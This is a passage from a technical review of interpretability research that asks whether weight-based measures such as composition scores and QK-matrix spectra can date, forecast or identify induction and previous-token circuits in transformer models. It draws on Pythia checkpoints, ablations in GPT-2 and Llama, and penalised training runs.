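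In a two-layer attention-only model, a first-layer head can affect a second-layer head only through the residual stream, so the product of their matrices describes the whole connection apart from the attention patterns and normalisation. In a model with MLP layers, an MLP layer can read what one head wrote and write something else for a later head to use. The later head then depends on the earlier one even if their composition score is zero. Song and colleagues did see the same jump in a model with MLP layers, but copying doesn't require those layers, so the signal didn't need to pass through one, as it might in a language model.

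In most of these studies, the researchers also knew the algorithm before measuring anything. Hoogland and colleagues looked for an induction circuit that Elhage and colleagues had already described in the same type of model. Song and colleagues chose a task that this circuit solves, Muşat and colleagues built an architecture around the circuit, and Urdshals and Urdshals relied on McDougall's account of sorting. Their results show that the right measure responds when a known circuit forms. They are much weaker evidence that someone could discover an unknown circuit by scanning the weights. The multigram circuit comes closest to such a discovery, but the first clues to it came from running the model.

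A head's role also stays stable when a model learns a simple task, but it can change even in a small language model. In the model of Wang and colleagues, the first-layer head L0H7 mainly helped to predict one set of multigrams at step 8,500. By the end of training, it supported bracket matching in the second layer. A composition curve for L0H7 and a bracket-matching head therefore includes a period when L0H7 had a different role, and a score from that period doesn't necessarily mean that the later circuit was already forming. The same caution applies to Li's curves for Pythia, because he chose the heads at the final checkpoint.

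## Do the weights reveal a circuit before its behaviour appears?

Weight-based measures change as circuits form in small models, but a forecast needs more than that. It helps to keep three claims apart.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The weights date the circuit | a measure changes sharply during the same stretch of training as the behaviour |
| The weights give early warning | the measure changes while the behaviour is still absent |
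| The weights identify the head | someone ranks all heads at an early checkpoint, and the head at the top later takes the role |

A measure can support one of these claims without the others. For example, an average over all heads might rise before a circuit forms, but it would not show which heads will belong to the circuit. A chance difference in the starting weights might favour one head from step 0 without showing when it will begin to attend to the previous token.

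### The history of two Pythia models

Li tested all three claims on 22 public checkpoints each of Pythia-410m and Pythia-160m, spaced roughly logarithmically from step 0 to step 143,000. At each checkpoint he computed every head's directional fraction, the imaginary share of its eigenvalues, and its rotary share, the part of its rotary weights that the static QK matrix leaves out. He also computed K-composition between the eventual previous-token head and the induction heads. To measure the behaviour, he ran each checkpoint and recorded previous-token scores, prefix-matching scores, and how much lower the loss was on the second copy of a random sequence than on the first.

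Each Pythia training step uses 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens, which gives the approximate steps in the table.

| Tokens | Steps | Behaviour | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 billion | 0–240 | scores near 0.01 | all measures at their random baselines |
| 1 to 4 billion | 480–1,900 | previous-token score goes from 0.37 at step 512 to 0.95 at step 1,000, and induction follows | K-composition rises, and the previous-token head's rotary share jumps from the bottom 4% of heads to the top 10% |
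| 4 to 300 billion | 1,900–143,000 | circuit already present | median imaginary share falls from 0.61 to 0.395 (410m) and 0.453 (160m) |

Both models had a previous-token score of 0.37 at step 512, although one is more than twice the size of the other. The previous-token head's rotary share also rose slowly from 0.500 and ended at 0.578 in both.

The typical head's eigenvalues therefore changed most after the circuit had formed, and this change took most of the training run. Dating the circuit by the median would place its formation far too late.

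Li had written down three questions before he downloaded any checkpoint.

- Does the rotary signature of the previous-token head appear before or after the behaviour? Its rank among the other heads jumped in the same interval as the behaviour, while its absolute value lagged behind.
- When do the other heads lose their rotational structure? They lose it after the circuit has formed.
- Can one pick out the future previous-token head from its spectrum before it forms? Li found no reliable way to do so.

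These answers support using weights to date a circuit's formation to within the interval between two checkpoints, but, at least for the spectra of single heads, not to predict its behaviour in advance or identify which circuit has formed.

### The gap between steps 512 and 1,000

Most of the circuit formation happens between steps 512 and 1,000, where there are no public Pythia checkpoints. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) counts 154 public checkpoints for each Pythia model: step 0, the powers of two up to 512, and every thousandth step from 1,000 to 143,000. Li describes his checkpoints as half a doubling apart, but this gap is nearly a full doubling, or about a billion tokens.

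By step 512, the previous-token head already had a score of 0.37, but its rotary share was still among the lowest 4% in the model. So in these two runs, a high rotary rank can't have been an early warning of attention to the previous token, and the attention may have appeared first.

If ranks at that point were random, both heads would be in the bottom 4% only about once in 600 cases. An unusually low rotary share might therefore mark a head partway through forming, but this pattern was noticed afterwards and would need testing on other models.

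The order is less certain for induction. K-composition and the prefix-matching score both rose after attention to the previous token had begun, and the checkpoints can't show which of the two rose first. Even if K-composition rose before the prefix-matching score, the previous-token score would be an earlier sign of the circuit, and measuring it takes only a short run of the model. Attention to the previous token also rose first in Hoogland and colleagues' two-layer language model.

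### Why a short lead is plausible

Attention responds slowly at first to a growing score. Suppose a head chooses among 50 positions, and its score for the right one exceeds each of the other 49 by s. The right position then gets an attention weight of

e^s / (e^s + 49)

Let s grow steadily from 0 to 8 over 800 training steps.

| Step | s | Attention to the right position |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
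| 100 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 200 | 2 | 0.13 |
| 400 | 4 | 0.53 |
| 600 | 6 | 0.89 |
| 800 | 8 | 0.98 |

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) puts the noise in early induction scores at about 0.1. In this example, attention passes 0.1 at about step 170, when s has already covered a fifth of its range. A weight-based measure that followed s closely could detect the change up to 170 steps earlier. The public Pythia checkpoints are too far apart to show a lead that short.

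A lead like this would partly reflect a difference in sensitivity, because the same growth in the weights drives both curves and the less noisy one crosses its detection threshold first. A fair comparison would define the start of both curves by the same rule, such as the first checkpoint at which each is five standard deviations above its own baseline, and would repeat the comparison over several training runs.

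Whether a weight-based measure changes before the behaviour also depends on which behaviour is measured. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that a model's accuracy at continuing repeated sequences rose slightly later than its prefix-matching score. Accuracy improves only when the right token becomes the model's top prediction, so it stays the same if that token rises from last among 50,257 to second. A weight-based measure could therefore change before accuracy does without changing before the attention pattern.

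### Denser series of checkpoints

Few public models have checkpoints close enough together to show whether a circuit appears in the weights before its behaviour does. Aoyama and colleagues point out that OLMo's checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so the first one saved during training comes at 4 billion tokens, probably after the model's induction heads formed. They therefore relied on Pythia among the public models.

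Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, found even Pythia's checkpoints too far apart, so they trained a new Pythia-14M and saved it every 100 steps for the first 20,000. The training text came from the same dataset but in a different order, so the new run isn't simply the public run with more checkpoints.

Lee and colleagues compared the model's induction scores with a measure of influence, which estimates how giving one token more weight in training would change the loss on another. The induction score began to rise just before the influence between repeated tokens did. This shows that 200 checkpoints are enough to tell which of two closely spaced signals came first. They did not track a weight-based measure, but anyone with the saved checkpoints could add one without further training.

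Another of their experiments suggests that something measurable can change long before the behaviour. In a model with 3 million parameters, induction heads formed at around step 7,000, but the influence measure had been changing faster since about step 2,000. The direction of the change meant that training on one repeated pattern was helping more with others. Lee and colleagues then retrained the model several times, each time giving induction tokens four times the usual weight for 500 steps. Starting this at step 4,000 or 5,000 made the heads form as early as step 5,000, while starting it near the beginning of training delayed them or kept stable ones from forming. However, estimating influence requires many runs of the model on text, and in the 14M model the induction score came first. The experiment is therefore a reason to look for an early signal in the weights, but it isn't evidence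 that one exists.

Chen and colleagues retrained the four smallest Pythia models with the official settings, data order and random seeds, and saved extra checkpoints around the time particular heads formed. The table gives the range of steps they analysed for each head.

| Model | Previous-token head | Steps | Induction head | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | L2H2 | 0–1,199 | L3H3 | 1,000–1,999 |
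| Pythia-31M | L3H0 | 0–1,099 | L4H3 | 0–1,199 |
| Pythia-70M | L3H3 | 0–899 | L4H3 | 0–999 |
| Pythia-160M | L4H10 | 0–699 | L5H10 | 0–799 |

The range for the previous-token head ends earlier in every model, by 100 steps in three models and by 800 in the smallest. The researchers chose these ranges to cover each head's formation, so they show the order only roughly. In the 70M and 160M models, all four ranges end between the public checkpoints at steps 512 and 1,000.

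The retrained 160M model is probably the best existing one for answering this question, because Li studied the public version of the same model. Composition scores from the retrained model's extra checkpoints would fill the gaps in his curves.

### Can anyone pick out the head in advance?

Li chose his heads with hindsight. To test a forecast, one would instead rank the heads at an early checkpoint from the weights alone, fix the list, and compare it with the heads that later take the role. Pythia-410m has 384 heads, so a random list of ten would include a given head 2.6% of the time. A single success would be encouraging but could still be luck, so a proper test needs several runs with different seeds.

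Li's negative answer is based on the spectra of single heads in two models, not on composition scores. Nobody seems to have ranked every pair of heads in Pythia-410m by composition score at, say, step 256 and checked whether the pair that later forms the induction circuit was near the top.

Such a ranking would also have to beat a guess based on the head's layer. In all four models that Chen and colleagues retrained, the previous-token head is in the third, fourth or fifth layer, just before the induction head's layer. Someone who guessed the right layer and then picked a head at random would find the previous-token head one time in 4 in the 14M model and one time in 12 in the 160M model.

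Some papers use "predict" to describe a comparison between heads in a fully trained model. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) introduces a measure, ρ, that is low when a head's weights interact little with rotary encoding. In four trained models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, the rank correlation between ρ and the induction score was between −0.55 and −0.74. Each model's ten strongest induction heads were all in the lowest 7% to 30% of heads by ρ, depending on the model.

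In a model with 384 heads, those shares would be 27 and 115 heads. According to the paper, a low ρ is necessary but not sufficient for induction. The measure therefore narrows the search for induction heads in a trained model, but a correlation in that model doesn't show that the same heads had a low ρ before they learned induction.

The early weights may not determine which heads become induction heads. Chen and colleagues changed the training data by adding or removing the samples that most affected an induction head. The heads kept their roles in the 14M model, but in the 160M model some stopped acting as induction heads, one of them losing 0.26 of its induction score, and other heads seemed to take over. Chen and colleagues treat this result as preliminary. If it is confirmed, the weights from before the data change could at most have made some heads more likely than others to take on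 the role.

A circuit can also form without the usual rotary signature, so a measure that relies on that signature can miss it. In small two-layer models, Li added a training penalty that pushed the rotary share of every head towards zero. Previous-token heads still formed, one of them with a rotary share of 0.005, and took only about 1.4 times as long to do so.

### A forecast that needs no weights

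An early warning from the weights is useful only if it improves on what one can predict before training starts. Aoyama and colleagues offer a simple rival:

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 C^0.62)

Doubling the number of sequences in each batch makes induction heads emerge after about 23% fewer training steps, and doubling the number of tokens in each sequence makes them emerge after about 35% fewer.

The study fitted the formula to 35 models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters. For each model, it fitted three connected straight lines to the curve of the model's highest prefix-matching score, one each for the flat start, the steep rise and the plateau. The bend between the first two lines counted as the emergence point. Model size made no detectable difference (p = 0.97).

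For Pythia, with B = 1,024 and C = 2,048, the formula gives about 390 steps, or 0.8 billion tokens. That falls between the end of Li's quiet phase at 0.5 billion tokens and the start of his formation window at 1 billion. This agreement doesn't independently confirm the formula, because six of the 35 models are Pythia models.

Aoyama and colleagues tested their formula by cross-validation, fitting it to 28 models and predicting the emergence step of the other seven. Most values of R² were between 0.8 and 0.9, where 1 is a perfect prediction. They also report a correlation of 0.986 between predicted and observed token counts, which overstates the formula's accuracy. Both counts multiply the number of steps by the number of tokens per step, which ranged from about 500 to 2 million, so they would correlate strongly even if the predicted number of steps were poor.

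A weight-based early warning should do better than this using a checkpoint saved before the rise. For the public Pythia models, that checkpoint has to be from step 256 or earlier, because step 512 comes after the predicted emergence point.

The best test would use runs with the same batch size and sequence length, because the formula predicts the same step for all of them. That prediction seems to be wrong for Pythia-14M, which is not among the 35 models. The formula again gives 390 steps, but Chen and colleagues, whose analysis of the model's induction head starts at step 1,000, place its emergence at around steps 1,400 to 1,500. The two groups measured induction on repeated sequences of different lengths, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large difference. A weight-based measure that showed the delay by step 256 would provide information that the formula does not.

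The formula also omits the content of the training data. Chen and colleagues made induction heads form faster by repeating influential samples, many of them repetitive text such as XML and LaTeX. Aoyama and colleagues varied the share of training passages that contained repeated word pairs. This clearly changed how steeply the prefix-matching score rose, but its effect on the emergence point was not significant (p = 0.12).

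Data statistics can also help to forecast whether induction heads will form at all. Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 two-layer models on artificial text while varying two quantities. P_A is the share of tokens that repeat an earlier token in the sequence, and P_B is how often the next token then repeats as well. The boundary between models with and without induction heads was approximately

P_B = 0.156 × P_A^(−0.378)

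For the heads to form, the next token must repeat about 37% of the time if 10% of tokens repeat an earlier one, and about 89% of the time if only 1% do. Near the boundary, whether the heads formed also depended on how uneven the token frequencies were and whether the tokens fell into categories. Predictions from the two statistics are least certain there, so a weight-based measure would be most useful.

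## Does a high score mean that the model uses the structure?

A high composition score means that one head writes strongly into directions that a later head reads strongly, but the model's predictions may not depend on that connection. The projection kernel's match with known head classes doesn't show that the model uses the connection either, because two heads can both have known roles without depending on each other. To test whether a model uses a connection, researchers change or remove it and measure the effect on the attention or the loss.

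### What a score leaves out

The singular value decompositions of two heads show exactly how much a K-composition link adds to an attention score. Let x be the residual stream at the later head's query position, and y the vector that the earlier head attended to. The link adds

x^T W_QK(2) W_OV(1) y = Σ_i Σ_j (p_i · x) t_i (v_i · u_j) s_j (w_j · y)

The composition score uses only the three middle factors, which are the two singular values and the match between the written and read directions. The outer factors depend on the text. If the tokens that the earlier head attends to have almost no component along w_j, or the queries have almost none along p_i, the term stays near zero even when the written and read directions match well.

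*Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a direction that acts only on certain words. In L11H25 of Llama 3.2-1B, the second-largest singular value of the QK matrix belongs to a pair of directions that matches festival words in the query with months and holidays in the key. The head attends from "pumpkin" to an earlier "Halloween", and setting the singular value to zero weakened this attention. In a text without holidays, the pair would probably contribute very little. The evidence comes from a few selected sentences. A language model wrote the descriptions of the directions, and this method can also produce plausible descriptions of random directions.

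Even an active link may not change where a head attends, because the softmax can be saturated. Suppose a head attends over 50 positions, the 49 incorrect positions have equal scores, and the link adds 2 to the score of the correct position.

| Lead of the right position, with the link | Attention to it | Lead without the link | Attention to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.53 | 2 | 0.13 |
| 12 | 0.9997 | 10 | 0.998 |

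The same contribution makes a large difference in the first row and almost none in the second. A link also has no effect on attention if it adds the same amount to every position's score, which would happen if the earlier head wrote nearly the same vector at every position.

Removing one link may change nothing because other heads do the same job. Song and colleagues removed induction heads from Llama-3-70B, which has 5,120 heads, by setting their attention to zero in order of their induction scores. They then compared the model's accuracy on 100 GSM8K problems with its accuracy after removing the same number of random heads.

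| Heads removed | Accuracy without induction heads | Accuracy without random heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 50 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 150 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| 200 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| 250 | 0.51 | 0.87 |

Someone who stopped at 150 heads would have concluded that the model doesn't need induction heads for these problems. The remaining heads may have been enough until too few were left. The heads ranked between 150 and 250 may also matter more for this task than those with higher induction scores. The experiment can't distinguish between these two explanations.

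Whether a model needs a head also depends on the prompt, which weight-based scores don't take into account. Song and colleagues removed the 50 strongest induction heads from several models with 7 billion parameters or more. The models could still complete the name task with ordinary names and sort objects into categories from examples in the prompt. Their accuracy fell markedly when arbitrary symbols such as "&^" replaced the names or the category labels. Song and colleagues suggest that the models can fall back on memorised facts in the ordinary versions.

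Low scores can also be misleading. A signal between two heads may pass through an MLP layer, which composition scores don't cover, and even a direct link can be hard to see if it occupies only one of a head's many directions.

### Narrow channels between heads

Each singular component of the earlier head's OV matrix, s_j u_j w_j^T, has its own composition score with the later head. Call it c_j. For K-composition,

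c_j² = Σ_i a_i (v_i · u_j)²

and the squared score of the whole head is the weighted average Σ_j b_j c_j². A single strong component can therefore disappear among 63 others.

Suppose two heads in GPT-2 small each have 64 equal singular values, and one direction that the first head writes coincides exactly with one direction that the second head reads. The remaining directions are random. The score for the whole head is about 0.039, slightly above the baseline of 0.036. The score for the shared component alone is 0.125, more than three times the baseline.

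In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) used this decomposition to look for links in GPT-2 small's circuit for the name task. They had first tried whole-head scores, but heads with a known interaction didn't reliably score higher than random heads. The table shows their results from scoring the 64 components separately, numbered from zero in order of singular value.

| Link | Input | Components that stand out |
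|---|---|---|
| S-Inhibition head L8H6 to Name Mover L9H9 | query | component 2, five standard deviations above the head's average |
| duplicate-token head L3H0 to S-Inhibition heads | value | components 1 and 2 |
| previous-token head L4H11 to induction head L5H5 | key | none |

A plausible reason for the difference is that the links carry different amounts of information. An S-Inhibition head only has to indicate which of two names to avoid, which takes one dimension. A previous-token head has to pass on the identity of any token in the vocabulary, which takes many. This would also explain why whole-head K-composition worked well when Li used it to rank the sources of induction heads, since averaging over components does little to obscure a link that uses many of them.

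### Interventions on single components

To test whether the model uses these components, Merullo and colleagues measured how well L9H9 avoids the repeated name. Their inhibition score is the head's attention to the right name minus its attention to the first mention of the repeated one, and it averages about 0.7 in the unedited model. They set one singular value of an S-Inhibition head to zero, rebuilt the head's weights and ran the model again. Removing the component with the highest composition score generally lowered the inhibition score by 7% to 14%, but had little effect in L7H3.

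In another experiment, they replaced a head's whole output with a multiple of one component's output direction, so the output contained nothing the head had read from the prompt. They used 200 prompts, half of which mentioned the right name first. For component 1 of L8H10, a multiple with one sign made L9H9 avoid the first name and one with the other sign made it avoid the second, whichever name the prompt repeated. The direction therefore carries a name's position rather than its identity. Directions from random heads and from other components of the same heads didn't have this effect.

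Makelov and colleagues (2024) showed that forcing activity along a chosen direction can change the output through a pathway the model doesn't normally use, so results of this kind need careful interpretation. Merullo and colleagues checked their channel by swapping only its activity between pairs of minimally different prompts.

| What the researchers swapped | Loss of preference for the right name | Answers that switched |
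|---|---|---|
| the channel found from the weights | 97.5% | 35% |
| Makelov and colleagues' baseline | −8% | 0% |
| a direction optimised for this effect | 111.5% | 45.1% |

The channel does nearly as well as a direction optimised for the purpose. An unused pathway can also produce a large effect, so the effect alone can't rule one out. But an unused pathway is less likely here because these directions came from the weights, not from a search for a large effect.

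The channel also matters in a task with longer lists. The prompt names several objects, then repeats all but one, and the model should supply the missing object. Merullo and colleagues varied three S-Inhibition components together and found combinations of values that made L9H9 attend to particular positions in the list. When they chose values that directed L9H9 to the right answer, accuracy rose from 64% to 86% with three objects. With eight objects, it rose to about 51%, roughly what the unedited model achieves with four. They had to know the right answer to choose these values, so the improvement measures what the channel can carry. The unedited model may use it less fully.

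One of their experiments used training checkpoints of Pythia-160m, where they found a similar link from L6H6 to L9H5, again mostly through a single component. They took that component from the final model and added it to the same head at earlier checkpoints, which strengthened the inhibition, while subtracting it weakened the inhibition. The later head could apparently respond to the signal before the earlier head was producing it at full strength. A composition curve can't show this imbalance because it reduces both heads to one number.

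### The highest score in the model

Merullo and colleagues also ranked the components of all earlier heads by their query composition with L9H9. Component 0 of L8H3 ranked first, above every component of the S-Inhibition heads, but removing it changed the inhibition score by less than 0.01.

L8H3 seems to have a different role, attending from a verb to an earlier noun that suits it, as from "eating" to "pork". In 84 pairs of short test sentences, it gave about 35% of its attention to suitable nouns and about 5% to unsuitable ones. Merullo and colleagues suspected that it points L9H9 to words worth copying. They tested this by adding component 0's output direction, multiplied by −1,000, to the residual stream. L9H9's attention to the token that L8H3 had attended to rose from 9% to 12% on average, but not consistently across examples.

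The link may therefore matter on other text. But a weights-only search for the heads that control L9H9 in the name task would have ranked a head with no measurable role in that task at the top.

### Do the largest singular directions matter most?

Unlike the components that matter for the name task, L8H3's component 0 has the largest singular value in its head. Merullo and colleagues compared components with the largest singular values to those that matter for the task by reducing every S-Inhibition head to a single component.

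| What remains of each S-Inhibition head | Average inhibition score |
|---|---|
| everything | 0.7 |
| the high-scoring component that affects L9H9 | 0.3 |
| the component with the largest singular value | 0.04 |

One well-chosen component per head preserves almost half of the effect, while the strongest component preserves almost none. The well-chosen components still have large singular values. Of the 64 in each head, component 1 in L8H10 has the second-largest, component 2 in L8H6 the third-largest and component 6 in L7H9 the seventh-largest.

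This is compatible with the experiments of Yunis and of Borodin and colleagues, in which the larger singular values accounted for most of a network's overall performance. Both results would hold if most of a head's useful directions were among its stronger ones, but its different functions used different directions. A large singular value would then be evidence that a direction does something, but not that it contributes to the circuit under study. This is a problem for composition scores because a head's strongest direction can dominate the score for a pair of heads even when the connection that matters uses a weaker one.

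The direct comparison covers only one group of heads in one small model, and reducing a head to a single component changes it drastically. Repeating the comparison on other known circuits would show whether the strongest direction is usually irrelevant or whether the S-Inhibition heads are unusual.

### Do similar weights give similar attention?

In a model without rotary encoding or biases, two heads in the same layer with identical QK matrices have identical attention patterns. Heads in different layers can attend differently even with the same matrix, because the residual stream changes between layers. Two heads with quite different matrices can also have similar attention patterns, for example when both attend mostly to the first token.

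Cho and colleagues tested how strongly similarity of weights correlates with similarity of attention in Llama 3.2-1B. They represented each of the model's 512 heads by the strongest singular component of its QK matrix, t_1 p_1 v_1^T. For every pair of heads, they calculated the Frobenius norm of the difference between the two components. They then ran the model on 256 sentences from the Pile and computed the average cosine similarity between the two heads' attention matrices. Heads with closer components had more similar attention, but the correlation was weak.

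The paper describes the correlation as statistically significant. But with 130,816 pairs, a correlation of only about 0.005 would pass the usual test, which assumes that the pairs are independent. They aren't, because each head appears in 511 of them. Significance is therefore weak evidence that the relation is useful.

The choice of distance may partly explain why the correlation is so weak. With primes marking the second head, the squared distance is

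t_1² + t_1′² − 2 t_1 t_1′ (p_1 · p_1′)(v_1 · v_1′)

The residual stream in this model has 2,048 dimensions, so two unrelated directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value. The last term contains the product of two such cosines, so it is negligible for unrelated heads. For most pairs, the distance would depend almost entirely on the size of the two singular values, not on whether the heads respond to similar inputs.

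Another explanation, from Cho and colleagues, is that heads in different layers receive inputs that aren't well aligned. The model may also use rotary encoding, in which case the static QK matrix leaves out part of the score. Comparing only heads within a layer, with the rotary part included, would be a much fairer test. The present result is too weak to justify comparing weights instead of attention patterns.

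### Exchanging heads in larger models

Song and colleagues tested whether the link between previous-token and induction heads depends on particular pairs in ten models, from GPT-2 small to Gemma 2 9B. In each model, they selected the heads that behaved most like previous-token or induction heads on repeated random sequences, then kept those that belonged to a pair with a diagonal score of at least 2.3, which is far above chance. Their published lists average nine induction heads and seven previous-token heads per model, although they swap the two numbers in their text.

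The researchers either shuffled the QK matrices among the selected induction heads or replaced them with the QK matrices of random heads outside the list. They then ran the edited models on sequences in which a random segment appeared three times, and measured the probability of the correct tokens in the third copy. Shuffling reduced this probability only mildly, whereas random replacement reduced it substantially. The same held when they edited the OV matrices of the previous-token heads.

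So the selected heads are roughly interchangeable, which fits with their sharing a common subspace. A high composition score between two of these heads needn't indicate a dedicated connection, because either head might work nearly as well with a different partner.

In some of the models, part of the interchangeability comes from the architecture. All the heads in a layer of Falcon-7B share one key matrix, and its ten selected induction heads are all in layer 5. In Mistral-7B, each group of four heads shares a key matrix, and the six selected induction heads belong to only two groups. Shuffling heads that share a key matrix exchanges only their query matrices. Falcon-7B also has just one selected previous-token head, so there is nothing to shuffle on the OV side. GPT-2 small has a separate key matrix for each head and showed the same pattern, so shared keys can't fully explain the interchangeability.

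To test the common subspace itself, Song and colleagues stacked the QK matrices of the selected induction heads and took the directions that their keys read most strongly. They used 50 of the 768 directions in GPT-2 small and about 5% of the dimensions in the larger models. They then used these directions as the columns of V to edit the quarter of each model's heads with the highest induction scores.

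| Edit | Replacement for W_QK | Accuracy in copying the third segment |
|---|---|---|
| keep only the subspace | W_QK V V^T | falls mildly |
| remove the subspace | W_QK (I − V V^T) | falls heavily |

The second row is weaker evidence than it looks, because removing the subspace that these heads read most strongly should damage them whether or not the previous-token heads write there. The first row is more informative. Copying still works when the edited heads can read keys from only a small fraction of the residual stream, so that fraction must contain most of the information they need for copying.

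### Removing half of a QK matrix

A QK matrix is the sum of a symmetric part S and an antisymmetric part A. Li removed each part in turn from every head of GPT-2 small, measured how much the loss on ordinary text rose for each edited head, and added up the increases over all 144 heads.

| Part removed | Total increase in loss |
|---|---|
| symmetric | 2.60 |
| antisymmetric | 0.39 |

By this measure, the symmetric part matters 6.7 times as much as the antisymmetric part. Jamil and Kapadia reached a similar conclusion for GPT-2 Large by editing all heads at once. The symmetric part is larger in most GPT-2 heads, so removing it changes the matrix more, which probably accounts for some of the difference. Removing the antisymmetric part raised the loss on ordinary text by at most 0.02 in every head.

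The results were different on repeated sequences, where removing the antisymmetric part of the induction head L5H1 raised the loss from 0.21 to 1.77. Removing it from the previous-token head L4H11 had the next-largest effect, raising the loss by about half. The other two induction heads, L5H5 and L6H9, ranked only seventh and eighth, with increases of about 0.03. Li's composition ranking did not predict this difference between the induction heads, since L4H11 was the top source for all three.

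None of the single-head measures predicted the size of the effect either. The directional fraction, the imaginary share, a related measure of the eigenvalues' imaginary parts and the norm of A all had correlations with it of about 0.1 or less. L5H1's sensitivity is especially surprising because induction heads in GPT-2 small tend to have a low directional fraction. Evidently, even a small antisymmetric part can be essential to a head.

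In three rotary models, Li removed the imaginary parts of the rotary weights from one head at a time and recorded which removal most increased the loss on repeated sequences. The static QK matrix doesn't contain these imaginary parts, and removing them makes the effect of distance the same in both directions.

| Model | Head with the largest effect | Rank by attention to the previous token | Loss before | Loss after |
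|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410m | L5H2 | 1 of 384 | 0.52 | 2.24 |
| Pythia-1.4B | L1H11 | 1 of 384 | 0.56 | 1.11 |
| Llama-3-8B | L14H26 | 2 of 1,024 | 0.30 | 0.91 |

If a head's sensitivity were unrelated to its attention to the previous token, the probability of such high ranks in all three models would be about one in 100 million. Li had predicted that the effect would fall on previous-token heads. But most strong previous-token heads showed no effect, including others that gave over half of their attention to the previous token, which he attributes to redundancy. Between 92% and 99% of all heads changed the loss by less than 0.01.

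In Llama-3-8B, the head that attends most to the previous token is in layer 0, which Li suggests is too early to feed the induction heads. Being in layer 0 can't be the full reason, because heads in that layer do feed induction heads in the two-layer models. The distance between the layers may matter more, since many components write to the residual stream between layer 0 and the induction heads.

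Measures of pairs may do better than these single-head numbers. Song and colleagues listed heads by their pair's diagonal score, highest first. In GPT-2 small, the top pair is L4H11 and L5H1, the two heads with the largest effects when Li removed the antisymmetric part. In Llama-3-8B, L14H26 comes first among the previous-token heads, ahead of any that attend to the previous token more strongly. The two studies used different methods and weren't designed to check each other, but their agreement covers only two models, and Song and colleagues had already narrowed the candidates by running the models on text.

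### Blocking a solution during training

Removing a component from a trained model shows whether that model depends on it. The other components developed alongside it, so the damage can be severe even if training could have produced a working model without it. Li therefore distinguishes three claims, which need different tests. The table applies them to the imaginary parts of the rotary weights.

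| Claim | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A trained model depends on them | remove them after training | loss on repeated sequences two to four times as high when one critical head loses them |
| Training finds solutions with them more easily | compare formation times with and without a penalty on them | induction forms about 1.4 times later with the penalty |
| They are necessary | penalise them from the start | induction still forms |

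The last two results come from two-layer attention-only models with four heads per layer and a 128-dimensional residual stream. Within a training sequence, a random rule determines the next token from the current one 90% of the time. Each sequence has its own rule, so the model can't memorise it and has to find earlier occurrences of the current token in the context.

Li trained five runs for each combination of position encoding and penalty.

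| Position encoding | Penalised part | Steps until induction forms | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| learned absolute | none | 600 | – |
| learned absolute | antisymmetric part of W_QK | 1,740 | 2.9 times |
| rotary | none | 940 | – |
| rotary | antisymmetric part of W_QK | about 1,560 | 1.7 times |
| rotary | imaginary rotary parts | about 1,300 | 1.4 times |

Both penalties reduced the penalised part almost to zero, yet every group of runs reached the lowest loss the task allows. In three of the four comparisons that Li planned in advance, including the one between the two unpenalised groups, every run in the slower group took longer than every run in the faster one. That gives p = 1/252, the smallest value possible with five runs in each group.

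A rotary head can find the previous token without the imaginary parts because the model can't look ahead. The cosine terms that remain give the same value for one position back and one position forward, but the forward position isn't available. Suppose the score depends on the distance δ as

2 cos(60° × δ) − cos(120° × δ)

The score equals 1 at the current position, 1.5 one position back and −0.5 two positions back. The previous token scores highest of these three, even though the score is the same for past and future tokens at equal distances. The score repeats every six positions, so the token five back also gets 1.5, and a real head would need more angles to distinguish it from the previous token. In Li's penalised runs, the score also peaked one position back, but it varied with distance differently than in the unpenalised runs.

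When he penalised the antisymmetric part instead, the rotary heads used the imaginary parts, which that penalty doesn't affect. Their scores depended on distance in the same way as in unpenalised runs. Models with learned positions don't have this alternative, so they had to match nearby positions symmetrically and rely on the causal mask to exclude later ones. This may be why their delay was the longest.

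Li had expected a different order of delays, and the long delay for learned positions surprised him most. It is also hard to reconcile with the fairly symmetric QK matrices of the strongest previous-token heads in GPT-2 small and other pretrained models with learned positions. These larger models therefore end up with a different solution from the one his small models find fastest. He notes that the larger models trained on about a thousand times as much data, which may have given them time to reach the slower solution. If so, a preference measured in a small model may not predict the weights of a large one.

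The delays may also overstate how hard the alternative solutions are to find, because any strong penalty could slow training. Penalizing a property unrelated to position would show the size of this effect. Li reports in a companion note that encouraging the symmetric solution in models with learned positions, without banning the antisymmetric one, led to the same outcome with a delay of only 1.3 times. More than half of the original delay may therefore come from the ban itself.

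None of the rotary runs combined the two penalties, so the experiment shows only that the models can do without either part while the other remains available. All the runs used tiny models and a task that rewards only induction. According to Li, the direct test of his account would be to pretrain larger models under the same constraints.

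## What does a weight-only sweep cost, and what does it save?

Computing all three composition scores for every pair of heads in GPT-2 small takes about as much work as running the model once on 1,000 tokens. A full sweep takes more work in larger models. Anyone who already knows which behaviour to test therefore saves little computing time by not running the model on text. A sweep saves more when it replaces tests that someone would have to repeat for every head or link.

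### Counting the operations

The counts in this section are calculated from the matrix sizes and are not measured running times. A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations.

GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads. There are 66 ways to choose two layers and 144 ways to choose one head from each, which gives 9,504 pairs. With three inputs per pair, a sweep produces 28,512 scores per checkpoint.

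Multiplying the full 768 × 768 matrices would take 768³ ≈ 453 million multiply-adds per score, or about 2.6 × 10¹³ operations in total. The low rank of the matrices makes most of this unnecessary. For K-composition, let X = W_K(2) W_O(1), which is only 64 × 64. Then

‖W_QK(2) W_OV(1)‖_F² = trace(X^T G_Q X G_V), with G_Q = W_Q(2) W_Q(2)^T and G_V = W_V(1) W_V(1)^T

The G matrices are also 64 × 64, and each head needs them only once.

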